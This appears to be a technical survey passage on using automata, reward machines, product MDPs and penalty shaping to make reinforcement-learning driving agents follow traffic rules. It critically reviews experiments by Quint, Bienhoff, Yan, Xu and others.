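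Small changes to a formula can reverse its effect. An engineer might replace a with (a ∨ m) so that the rule also covers a car that starts its episode right at the line. But a car that has stopped legally produces m again as it pulls away, which creates a new obligation to stop, and the next p violates it. The sequence a, m, s, m, p, which is a correct stop, becomes a violation. Compilation preserves the formula's meaning exactly, including any mistakes. In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

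### Rewarding progress with a reward machine

The stop-sign detector gives the same result for a car that has just stopped and crossed perfectly as for a car on a road with no stop signs, because both are in q₀ and produce p.

A reward machine can treat the two cars differently, because it attaches a reward to each transition. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a tuple (V, v_I, 2^P, ℝ, δ, σ). The states V, the initial state v_I and the transition function δ work as in a DFA, 2^P contains the possible sets of true propositions, and σ gives the reward, which can be any real number. A reward machine for the stop sign could look like this, with each entry showing the next state and the reward:

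| State | a | m | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Due, 0 | Clear, 0 | Clear, 0 | Clear, 0 |
| Due | Due, 0 | Due, 0 | Made, +0.5 | Clear, −1 |
| Made | Made, 0 | Made, 0 | Made, 0 | Clear, +0.5 |

The stopping car earns 0.5 at the stop and 0.5 at the crossing, for a total of 1, and the rolling car earns −1. The machine has no violation state, because the penalty is on the transition from "due" to "clear", but it needs the state "made" to recognize a legal crossing. Any violation detector can be turned into a reward machine by outputting −λ on each transition into an accepting state and 0 on all others.

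Rewards for progress can create loopholes that penalties do not. If the token a led from "made" back to "due", a car whose position estimate wavered around the 2-metre mark could collect the 0.5 reward repeatedly while standing still. The table prevents this by requiring the car to cross the line before it can earn another reward for stopping.

Shehab's project page, *Traffic Rule Compliant AVs using end-to-end RL*, presents a reward machine for this kind of rule. The machine combines a stop-and-go task with a safe following distance, and the car drives in highway-env. According to the page, the trained controllers obeyed the traffic laws in all tested scenarios and never collided. The page doesn't give the number of scenarios, which matters because a controller that fails in 14% of scenarios would still pass 20 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time. For the meaning of the machine's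 labels, it refers readers to a manuscript that is not yet out. The claim is plausible for a simple simulator, but nobody outside the project can check it yet.

### Learning the machine from rewards

The driving example in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Gavran and colleagues, is set in a residential area with priority roads. All horizontal roads on the map are priority roads, where the car must not stop at intersections. On the vertical roads, it must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection. The car earns a reward of 1 if it drives from A to B without breaking these rules, and 0 otherwise.

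| State | Stops at the intersection | Drives on to a priority road | Drives on to an ordinary road |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ (on a priority road) | v₃ | v₀ | v₁ |
| v₁ (on an ordinary road) | v₂ | v₃ | v₃ |
| v₂ (stopped on an ordinary road) | v₃ | v₀ | v₁ |
| v₃ (rule broken) | v₃ | v₃ | v₃ |

In the printed explanation of this machine, the state changes to v₀ when a car on an ordinary road has stopped and then drives straight. This should probably be v₁, since the car is still on an ordinary road. If the state were v₀, the car's next legal stop would count as a violation. The labels, as defined, are also the same for a car between two intersections and for one that drives straight through an intersection on an ordinary road without stopping. The machine therefore works only if the program ignores the steps between intersections or adds a label for being at an intersection.

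The agent has to infer this machine from rewards while it learns to drive. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each pair of state and action. Xu and colleagues keep one such table for every state of the machine. After each step, the program updates all the tables, because it can calculate what the same step would have earned from each machine state. For example, when the car drives through an intersection without stopping, the agent learns about driving on both priority and ordinary roads.

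The program repeats a short loop:

1. It runs an episode with its current guess at the machine.
2. It compares the rewards from the environment with those the guess would have output.
3. If they differ, it stores the episode's labels and rewards as a counterexample.
4. It searches for the smallest machine that reproduces every stored episode and continues with that one.

Suppose the initial guess always outputs 0. The car then reaches B legally and earns a reward of 1, so a one-state machine that outputs 1 at B replaces the guess. Later the car makes a forbidden stop on a priority road, reaches B and earns 0. The label at B is the same in both episodes but the reward differs, so no one-state machine can reproduce both rewards, and the search has to add a state.

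This search is hard because deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits the data is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. One option is to use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, to test k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until a machine fits. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that gives every observed beginning of an episode its own state, then merges states as long as the result still fits the data. This method may miss the smallest machine, so their proof that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy no longer applies.

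The proof has limited practical use because it requires episodes of at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. With only 20 environment states and 4 machine states, the minimum is 10,485,759 steps, while the driving experiment used episodes of 100 steps.

Even so, the agent learned an optimal policy for the driving task within 100,000 training steps, while two comparison methods still earned almost no reward after up to two million. The comparison favours the new method, however, because one of the other two was ordinary Q-learning with an extra record of which labels had ever occurred. After the car has made one stop and visited one priority road, that record no longer changes for those labels, so it can't show whether the car has stopped at the current intersection. The experiment shows that the agent needs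 the right memory, but it doesn't test whether an inferred machine works better than a handwritten one.

Learning from rewards also assumes that the environment already gives the correct reward, so somebody must have programmed the rule into the simulator or judged each episode. In one typical run, the final machine looked different from the true one but gave the same output for every label sequence that could occur on that map. Their outputs might differ on a map with different intersections.

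Newer methods try to learn reward machines without seeing rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally, with both the rewards and the machine's states hidden. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses recorded sequences of states. Several rules may fit such data. If every observed driver waits at least two seconds at a stop sign, we can't tell from the recordings whether a shorter stop would be legal.

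### Asking a language model

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) replaced the expert with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They told the model to act as an expert in American traffic rules and asked it how to turn right at an intersection. In further prompts, they asked it to match its steps to a list of propositions, such as "the light is green" and "there is a pedestrian", and then to give the states and transitions of a DFA.

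This DFA accepts the sequences that might earn a reward, and the learning program uses it as advice to narrow the search for the true reward machine. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues call a DFA compatible if it accepts every sequence that the true machine rewards. In one of their two driving tasks, the car could take any route to its destination, but the model's DFA required it to pass through a particular intersection. The agent then earned a reward on another route, which proved the DFA incompatible. The program added this counterexample to the prompt, and the model returned a DFA without that requirement. The number of prompts is limited, so if the model keeps making mistakes, the program eventually learns without advice.

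The advice reportedly made learning about 30% faster, averaged over five runs in a small grid-like town. If the program did not correct an incompatible DFA, learning could take longer than with no advice.

Checking compatibility only detects DFAs that reject legal turns. A DFA that omits the check for pedestrians still accepts every legal turn, so it is compatible, and no counterexample will reveal the omission. The omission does little harm in this experiment because the simulator's own reward still depends on pedestrians. But when an engineer uses a generated automaton as the penalty itself, nothing else supplies the missing check. Someone has to look for sequences that the automaton allows but the law forbids. The 2026 tests on the Virginia driving code suggest that some of these errors remain even when several newer models check one another.

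### Reward machines on a simulated highway

Yan and colleagues feed the safe distance they calculate for each neighbouring vehicle into a reward machine with four states: keeping the lane safely, keeping it unsafely, changing lanes safely and changing lanes unsafely. A lane change is safe only if the car keeps its distance from all four neighbours, in front and behind in both lanes. The reward is zero in the unsafe states. In the safe states, it is the car's speed divided by the desired speed, so a car driving at 7.3 m/s when the desired speed is 10 m/s receives 0.73 per step.

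Despite its name, this machine stores no past information that the rule needs. Formulas over the current positions, speeds and target lane define each state, regardless of the previous state, so a few if-statements would give the same rewards, as with Strict Turn. The results are therefore evidence about safe distances and how the system applies them, not about rules that depend on history.

Yan and colleagues also add a filter on the agent's actions, which are to speed up, slow down, keep the current speed or change lanes. A table lists the permitted actions for each of the 16 combinations of safe and unsafe gaps. The agent has 11 neural networks: one that can choose among all four actions, four that each lack one action and six that each lack two. If the first network's choice is not permitted, the program switches to the network trained without that action. If that network's choice is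 not permitted either, the program switches to the one trained without both actions. When all four gaps are unsafe, the table permits only keeping the current speed, a fallback that can't guarantee safety because the gap ahead is already too short.

A set of mapping functions lets the system treat wider roads and ramps as two-lane problems. The rivals in the main comparison are:

- plain RL, a network with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions;
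- a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of a safety constraint during training;
- expert takeover, in which a rule-based driver overrides unsafe actions;
- a safe-action check, which takes the highest-valued action that passes the safety rules;
- the same check with the mapping functions.

Training ran for 500,000 steps in CARLA, each an eighth of a second long, or about 17 hours of driving. The car could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h), which is slow for a highway. In the adversarial tests, neighbouring vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane. The table shows the percentage of test episodes without a collision.

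| Scenario | Plain RL | Lagrangian | Expert takeover | Safe-action check | Check with mapping | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 89.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 48.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 5.0 | 37.9 | 78.1 | 38.0 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| Merging, adversarial | 62.0 | 48.7 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
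| Exiting, adversarial | 27.5 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 85.8 | 92.7 |

In ordinary traffic, the simple safe-action check was almost as safe as the full system, but the full system completed the task more often. It took the exit in 80.2% of episodes, compared with 42.3% for the check and 50.2% for the check with mapping. On a multi-lane road with adversarial traffic, the full system collided in 13.4% of episodes. The paper's conclusion mentions collision-free behaviour in both training and deployment, but this result contradicts that for deployment.

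Yan and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time in the adversarial two-lane scenario. Removing the reward machine lowered the share of collision-free episodes from 92.9% to 87.1% and the average reward from 155 to 70. The collision-free share fell to 38.8% without the 11-network filter and to 37.7% without the mapping functions. The filter and the mapping functions therefore provided most of the protection against collisions, while the reward machine mainly improved how well the car drove.

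### Combining rules

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the driving literature lacked a mechanism for complying with several traffic laws at once and for relaxing a rule when necessary. Automata offer two ways to comply with several laws at once.

An engineer can merge two automata into a product automaton, whose states are pairs of states from the originals. Loose Turn has five states and Dithering has nine, so their product has up to 45. The program can also run the two automata separately and give the agent one input per state, set to 1 for each automaton's current state and 0 for the others. This provides the same information with only 14 inputs. The gap widens with each added rule. Adding Strict Turn and the three-state stop-sign detector increases the product to as many as 270 states, while separate automata need only 19 inputs.

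Many of the pairs cannot occur. In the corrected Dithering table, the sign of the state always matches the side of the last steering command. Loose Turn can be in state 1 or 2 only immediately after the car has steered right, so Dithering must then be in one of its four positive states. Likewise, Loose Turn's two left-turn states can occur only with Dithering's four negative states. When Loose Turn is in state 0, all nine Dithering states are possible. That makes 9 + 4 × 4 = 25 reachable pairs. A program that builds the product outward from the start state creates only those pairs.

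A product automaton is still useful when the rules interact. If a car in a left turn swings from sharp left to sharp right, it violates Loose Turn and Dithering in the same step, and separate automata penalize it twice for one movement. With a product automaton, the designer can set a single penalty for violating both rules at once, or decide which rule takes precedence when two rules require opposite actions.

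### Counting and real values

A finite automaton can count only by having a state for each number. Suppose the law required the car to stand still for three seconds at a stop sign. At ten steps a second, that is 30 consecutive s tokens, so the "stop due" state becomes 30 states, one for each count from 0 to 29. Any movement resets the count to 0. The three-state detector therefore grows to 32 states, or 62 if the simulator runs at 20 steps a second. Reading a token only every half second would reduce the 30 counting states to 6, but the automaton could then miss the car creeping forward between readings.

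Sometimes a better choice of what to remember avoids this growth. At a four-way stop where the first car to arrive goes first, there are 65 possible queues of up to four cars, counting the empty one. But a car that has just arrived only has to track which of the other three were already there, which gives eight cases.

Continuous quantities such as speed and force raise a similar problem, because a DFA can read only a finite set of tokens. One of the rules that Quint and colleagues tested on simulated robots limits the total force of the joint movements. Their translation function rounds each force to one of a few levels so that a DFA can approximate the total. The rounding errors can accumulate. If the levels are whole numbers, ten forces of 0.4 add up to 4, but the automaton counts 0.

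Symbolic automata replace tokens with conditions on the transitions. The stop-sign automaton could move from "stop due" to "clear" whenever the distance to the line is under 2 metres and the speed is under 0.1 m/s. The thresholds are then part of the automaton, so a program can check them along with the rest of it. In each state, every possible input must satisfy the condition on exactly one outgoing transition. If a state has two transitions with the conditions "speed below 0.1" and "speed above 0.1", the automaton has no next state at exactly 0.1 m/s, whereas "at most 0.1" and "at least 0.1" give it two.

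A symbolic automaton can test real values, but it has finitely many states, so it still needs to count. For the three-second rule, the engineer can add a stopwatch that restarts whenever the car moves, and have the transition test whether the stopwatch has reached three seconds. Quint and colleagues mention hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with continuous variables such as this stopwatch, as a possible extension of their framework. The stopwatch replaces the 30 counting states with one number, but the agent has to observe that number along with the automaton's state because both are part of the rule's memory.

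Thresholds can also be too coarse for learning, because the car gets the same token at 0.11 m/s as at 10 m/s. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a traffic rule's robustness as a graded reward. Robustness is a number that measures how far the car is from breaking the rule.

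## Giving the agent the automaton's state

An agent that cannot observe the automaton's state often can't predict the penalties it receives. State augmentation adds that state to the agent's observation. In experiments by Quint and colleagues on simulated robots, it cut violations by about half on average with little change in average return. In Bienhoff's CARLA experiment, it lowered the collision rate in 15 of 30 comparisons, no more than would be expected by chance.

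### The product of a decision process and an automaton

Running an automaton beside an MDP creates a larger process called the product MDP. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) traces its use in reinforcement learning to work by Sadigh and co-authors in 2014. The name comes from the Cartesian product, because each state of the new process is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The actions stay the same. When the car takes action a, the automaton moves to δ(q, T(s, a)), where T is the translation function. The transition probabilities are therefore

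P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, T(s, a)), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the rule forbids steering right immediately after steering left, and the automaton is in q₁ because the last command was to steer left. The car then steers right on a wet road, where it holds its line with probability 0.9 and slides with probability 0.1. The automaton moves to the violation state q₂ in both cases, so the pair (holds, q₂) has probability 0.9, (slides, q₂) has probability 0.1, and every pair with q₀ or q₁ has probability 0.

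*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, except that its automaton reads a label of the new state s′. An automaton for a steering rule has to read the action itself.

In the product, the penalty depends only on the current pair (s, q) and the action, which restores the Markov property. An agent that observes the whole pair needs no other memory of the past to act optimally. The CARLA agent observes only part of s, so adding q removes its uncertainty about the automaton's state but not about whether a van is behind the car.

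The program doesn't need to list all the pairs, because it only tracks the current one. The same construction works when history affects how the environment behaves, as when a pedestrian light changes some time after someone presses the button. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs Q-learning on the product of the observed state and a learned DFA, which governs this history-dependent behaviour rather than the reward.

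### Why the penalty looks random without the state

Two cars have the same speed and camera image, but one has just steered left (q₁) and the other has driven straight (q₀). The road bends slightly, so the environment gives a reward of 0.5 for steering right and 0.3 for driving straight. With a penalty of 1 for steering right just after steering left, the total reward for steering right is −0.5 for the first car and 0.5 for the second.

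An agent that can't tell the two cars apart can learn only the average result of each action, and that average depends on how often the automaton is in q₁ when this image appears. The table leaves out later rewards.

| Share of cases in q₁ | Always steer right | Always drive straight | Choose by automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

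Suppose the agent can't see the automaton's state. If q₁ occurs in 10% of cases, the agent does better by always steering right, which breaks the rule in that 10%. If q₁ occurs in 30% of cases, it does better by always driving straight, which gives up a harmless correction in the other 70%. Only an agent that sees the state can steer right in q₀ and drive straight in q₁.

The share of cases in q₁ also changes during training, because it depends on how often the agent steers left. An average that was correct after 100,000 steps may be wrong after 200,000, even though neither the road nor the rule has changed.

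### Encoding the state for a neural network

The usual encoding is a one-hot vector, which has one input per automaton state. For the three-state automaton, the vector is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Numbering the states 0, 1 and 2 in a single input would suggest an order and a distance between them, which most automata don't have. The dithering automaton is an exception, because its states run from −4 to 4 according to how far the wheel has swung.

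Bienhoff appends the one-hot vector to the 18 measurements, which include the car's speed and the navigation command. The measurement vector grows to 20 values for Strict Turn, 23 for Loose Turn and 27 for Dithering. It passes through three layers of 128, 256 and 512 neurons before the network combines it with the processed camera image. In the first layer, each automaton state has a separate weight for each neuron, and the network adds these weights to the neurons' inputs when the automaton is in that state. Dithering's nine states therefore need 1,152 extra weights, in a network of about 2.9 million.

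Quint and colleagues first compress the one-hot vector into a learned embedding, a short list of real numbers for each state. The list has ⌊log₂|Q|⌋ entries, which is log₂ of the number of automaton states, rounded down. An automaton with nine or ten states therefore gets three numbers per state, which are enough to distinguish the states because they are real numbers rather than binary digits. The embedding starts out uninformative and is trained with the rest of the network. Quint and colleagues noticed that agents given the state generally performed worse than agents without it at the very start of training, while the embedding was changing quickly, but soon overtook them.

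For Atari games, Quint and colleagues append the automaton's state after the last convolutional layer, because the convolutional layers process only images. For the simulated robots, whose observations are already lists of numbers, they append it to the input.

Manganaris and colleagues also give the agent the subgoals for the automaton's current state, such as the next place a robot has to reach. The program can then relabel a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the robot ended up, which gives the agent more rewards to learn from. This suits tasks with destinations, but a pure prohibition such as Dithering has no subgoals.

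If the translation function has memory, the agent's observation must include that memory too. Suppose the function sends the automaton a token only every fifth step, to keep a counting rule small. Two cars can then be in the same automaton state and about to take the same action, but the automaton will read only one car's action. The observation therefore needs five more inputs for the position in the five-step cycle.

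State augmentation also requires the car to run the automaton on every drive after training, along with whatever sensors supply its tokens, because the policy takes the automaton's state as an input.

### The Safety Gym experiment

In 2020, Quint and colleagues tested state augmentation in twelve Safety Gym environments. They used two robots: Point, which turns and moves, and Car, which has two separately driven wheels. Each robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. Training also used a Lagrangian penalty, which adjusts λ to keep the expected cost within a limit of 25.

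The robot's hazard readings rise as a hazard gets closer. The translation function takes the highest reading and rounds it to one of ten levels. Touching a hazard is a violation. The comparison agent used the same algorithm without the automaton's state.

Each result is given as a fraction of an unconstrained PPO agent's result. Return and violations are averages over the last 25 episodes of training, while the cost rate covers all of training.

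| Environment | Return, with state | Return, without | Violations, with state | Violations, without | Cost rate, with state | Cost rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.427 | 0.925 | 0.281 | 0.503 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.195 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.155 |
| Point-Button1 | 0.252 | 0.343 | 0.129 | 0.296 | 0.128 | 0.218 |
| Point-Button2 | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.130 | 0.255 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
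| Point-Push1 | 0.549 | 0.692 | 0.042 | 0.496 | 0.061 | 0.543 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 | 0.670 | 0.173 | 0.295 | 0.148 | 0.258 |
| Car-Goal1 | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.295 | 0.475 | 0.284 | 0.445 |
| Car-Goal2 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.108 |
| Car-Button1 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.118 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Car-Push1 | 0.737 | 0.882 | 0.032 | 0.387 | 0.069 | 0.420 |
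| Car-Push2 | 0.256 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.202 |

Quint and colleagues claim that the augmented agent strictly dominates the other in 6 of the 12 environments, meaning that it is at least as good on both return and cost and better on at least one. The count is correct if "cost" means the cost rate over all of training. If it means violations at the end of training, the augmented agent dominates in only four: Point-Button2, Point-Push2, Car-Goal1 and Car-Push2. The weakest of the six cases is Car-Button2, where the cost rates are 0.076 and 0.078 and both agents earn almost no return. The table gives no spread between training runs, so a gap that small could easily be chance.

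The agent without the state doesn't dominate in any environment on either measure. Averaged over all twelve, the augmented agent has about the same return (0.40 against 0.38), half the violations (0.14 against 0.28) and half the cost rate (0.13 against 0.26). These averages are better evidence for augmentation than the count of six. But the figures are relative to an unconstrained agent, so they don't show which agents met the limit of 25, and an agent already below the limit doesn't need to reduce its cost further.

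Quint and colleagues also plotted return against cost for a range of penalty sizes. They report that the augmented agents did better than the baseline at every penalty size in the environments they selected for the main text.

As described, the hazard automaton needs no memory, because the current reading determines the level. Its state therefore summarizes sensor data that the robot already receives. Quint and colleagues attribute the benefit to the structure this summary provides, which is plausible because one input for "very close to a hazard" is easier to learn from than a ring of separate distance readings. But the experiment does not test whether an agent benefits from seeing a history that it would otherwise have to remember.

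### The comparison in CARLA

Bienhoff's experiment includes rules that do need memory. For each of the three rules and five penalty sizes, he trained ten agents with the automaton's state and ten without it, and tested them after 1 million and 2 million steps. The table shows how much augmentation lowered the collision rate, in percentage points. A negative number means augmentation raised the rate.

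| Rule | Steps | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Turn | 1 million | 6.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | −4.9 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Strict Turn | 2 million | −4.1 | 3.1 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −10.8 | −3.3 |
| Loose Turn | 1 million | −0.8 | −1.2 | 7.6 | −0.7 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Loose Turn | 2 million | 1.8 | 0.7 | −5.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Dithering | 1 million | 2.3 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
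| Dithering | 2 million | −1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −2.7 | −0.4 |

Augmentation helped in 3 of 10 comparisons for Strict Turn and in 6 of 10 for each of the other rules. The average effect over all 30 comparisons was 0.07 points, which is practically zero.

The largest gain for Loose Turn, 7.6 points, comes mostly from one agent that learned to do almost nothing. It ran out of time in 94% of its episodes and collided in only 4%. Without that agent, the gain shrinks to about 2 points.

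Bienhoff attributes the pattern to the size of the automata. Strict Turn has only two states, so seeing the state adds nothing beyond the penalty. Dithering has nine, which give the agent information that can guide its next action. The explanation for Strict Turn is right in principle, since its automaton has no useful memory.

This makes Strict Turn a useful control. Its extra inputs can't help the agent predict penalties, yet adding them changed the collision rate by an average of 4.1 points, up or down. For Dithering, where the extra inputs should matter, the average change was only 1.8 points. Agents trained under Dithering varied less from run to run, so a small effect would be easier to detect there. But only two of the 30 differences are more than twice their standard error, as calculated from the reported spreads, and chance would produce about that many. Augmented agents did better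 in one (Dithering, λ = 0.1, 1 million steps) and worse in the other (Strict Turn, λ = 10, 2 million steps).

With the dithering rule, the early advantage of augmentation also fades. At 1 million steps, augmentation lowered collisions for four of the five penalty sizes, but at 2 million it did so for only two. Averaged over the penalty sizes, the collision rate of the agents without the state fell from 56.2% to 55.1%, while the augmented agents' rate rose from 54.9% to 55.5%. Seeing the state may have helped the agents learn the rule sooner without making them safer in the end, but the differences are too small to confirm this.

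Collisions are also an indirect measure of whether augmentation works. Seeing the automaton's state should help an agent avoid violations, but Bienhoff compares rates of success, timeout and collision. An agent could commit fewer violations, for example by no longer jerking the wheel, and still collide as often.

### When seeing the state should help

Augmentation helps most when a rule depends on events that are neither visible in the observation nor stored in the agent's own memory. Bienhoff's network has no memory of its own because it lacks recurrent layers, which would carry information from one step to the next. Dithering requires little memory, however. In the corrected table, the last four steering commands always determine the automaton's state, so an engineer could add those commands to the observation instead.

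The agent needs a much longer memory for the stop-sign rule. A car that stops a metre before the line and then creeps forward at 0.1 m/s takes ten seconds, or 100 steps, to reach it. The camera image at the line is the same whether or not the car has stopped. Storing the past 100 speeds would let the agent determine whether it had stopped, but three inputs for the automaton's state are enough.

Loose Turn resets after each violation, so an agent that sees the violation state can also learn that the next wrong turn will not be penalized. The designer should remove the reset before showing the state to the agent.

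A recurrent network might learn to track the state by itself. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with small hidden automata. At each step, the agent and chance are equally likely to pick the next token, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The agent sees every token but never the state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier to read the true state from the network's internal activity.

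Allchin's network could represent the states when trained on the correct answers, but it often failed to learn them from reward. On a task that required ending with an even number of 1s, agents trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which Bienhoff also used, did no better than random play, even with five times the training. PPO did better but learned the state only partially.

The hardest automata were those in which no token leads two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep count throughout. The agents failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 such automata, compared with 20 of the 50 others. The driving rules belong to the easier group, because a straight command returns Dithering to state 0 from any state, and passing the line has much the same effect in the stop-sign rule. Loose Turn behaves like a counter while the car steers the wrong way, which is another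 reason to remove its reset. Driving penalties also arrive as soon as a violation occurs, which makes them easier to learn from than a single reward at the end. Allchin's results suggest that a recurrent driving agent has a reasonable chance of learning such states, but it may not, since agents failed on 20 automata in the easier group.

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) trained a separate memory network to predict whether the agent will satisfy the rule later in the episode. The policy received this network's internal features in place of the automaton's state. They tested this method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to visit landmarks repeatedly while avoiding a forbidden area and a second robot. A simple classifier could identify the true automaton state from the features with 99.6%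 accuracy.

The robot with a learned memory earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that received the automaton's state directly. The methods also differed in their training algorithms and in how they shaped the reward, so this doesn't show that a learned memory is better than the true state. The learned-memory method converged the slowest, which Brozovich and colleagues attribute to the missing automaton state and the lack of reward shaping.

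A learned memory becomes more attractive as the automaton grows. In another task from the same study, the agent had to complete one errand several times and then a second errand the same number of times. An automaton that can count up to 15 repetitions of each needs 137 states. The agent that received this automaton's state managed only two repetitions, while four of the five agents with the learned memory reached nine and the fifth managed one. Dithering needs nine inputs and the stop-sign rule three, so for rules of this size, supplying the state is simpler than training a second network to infer it.

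## Turning violations into reward penalties

An engineer can discourage violations by deducting a fixed amount from the reward each time one occurs, a method Bienhoff tested in CARLA. A second method also deducts reward when the agent moves towards a violation and returns it when the agent backs away. A theorem from 1999 shows that these extra adjustments don't change which policy is best, provided the program meets certain conditions. Other methods replace the fixed deduction with a graded score for the rule or with a reward learned from ranked drives.

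### A fixed deduction at each violation

The sparse penalty changes the reward at each step to

r′ = r − λF(q)

where r is the environment's reward, λ is the penalty size, and F(q) is 1 if the automaton's state q is a violation and 0 otherwise. Bienhoff subtracts the same amount whether the environment's reward is positive or negative.

This penalty is meant to change which policy is best. On the slight bend described earlier, steering right just after steering left earns 0.5 and driving straight earns 0.3. If later rewards are equal, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the first reward to 0.4, so breaking the rule still earns more. Driving straight becomes the better choice only when the penalty λ is above 0.2.

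A sparse penalty gives the agent no immediate feedback about near misses. Under Loose Turn, one slight wrong turn moves the automaton into a warning state (1 or −1) without a penalty, so the agent has to commit violations before it can learn that the preceding step was risky. Quint and colleagues also point out that an engineer who wants violations to be rare may choose a penalty that is large compared with the reward, and the agent may then become too cautious early in training and explore too little.

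### Charging for moving towards a violation

Quint and colleagues propose a dense cost that depends on the automaton's state before a step, q, and after it, q′:

G′(q, q′) = G(q′) + β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q))

G is the sparse cost, here 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere. Φ is the potential function, which should be higher for states closer to a violation. γ is the agent's discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. The program subtracts λG′ from the reward, so the added term lowers the reward when Φ rises and raises it when Φ falls.

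Bienhoff describes one way of calculating the potential from experience, as the share of visits to a state that end in a violation:

Φ(q) = violations after visiting q / visits to q

If the car enters a warning state 1,000 times and 300 of those visits lead to a violation, Φ is 0.3. Φ depends on how long after each visit the program keeps counting violations. If it counts until the end of a 2,800-step episode, a single late violation counts against every state the car visited earlier. If the car always commits a violation eventually, Φ is close to 1 everywhere and can't be used to tell safe states from risky ones.

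Quint and colleagues use the expected time to the next violation instead:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps to a violation / baseline)

They set the baseline to the episode length divided by the number of violations allowed. An episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25 violations gives a baseline of 40 steps.

| Expected steps to a violation | Calculation | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1/2)^0.25 | 0.84 |
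| 40 | (1/2)^1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | (1/2)^5 | 0.03 |

The potential is between 0 and 1, and is nearly 0 in states far from a violation. Quint and colleagues found that the exact baseline made little difference.

Averaging the time until a violation can still hide danger. If half the visits to a state lead to a violation after 2 steps and the other half after 398, the expected time is 200 steps and Φ is only 0.03. Calculating (1/2)^(steps / baseline) for each visit and then averaging gives 0.48, which better reflects the risk. The program also needs a rule for visits with no later violation in the episode, because they have no waiting time to average.

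### The costs under Loose Turn

Suppose Φ is 0.1 in Loose Turn's start state, 0.5 in the two warning states and 1 in the two violation states. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and a violation cost of 1, the dense costs are as follows.

| Move | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to start | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 | −0.001 |
| Start to warning | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.1 | 0.395 |
| Warning back to start | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.5 | −0.401 |
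| Warning to violation | 1 + 0.99 × 1 − 0.5 | 1.49 |
| Start to violation | 1 + 0.99 × 1 − 0.1 | 1.89 |
| Violation to start | 0.99 × 0.1 − 1 | −0.901 |

A slight wrong turn now reduces the reward by 0.395 immediately. Correcting it on the next step adds back 0.401, while continuing it subtracts another 1.49. These immediate penalties are much larger than under the sparse penalty, but most of the difference disappears over a few steps. The next table gives discounted totals for four three-step manoeuvres that begin in the start state.

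| Steering | States | Sparse total | Dense total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight three times | 0, 0, 0 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Slightly wrong, then straight twice | 1, 0, 0 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Slightly wrong twice, then straight | 1, 2, 0 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Sharply wrong, then straight twice | 2, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Each dense total is 0.003 below the sparse one, so the manoeuvres rank in the same order with the same gaps between them, and only the timing of the penalties differs.

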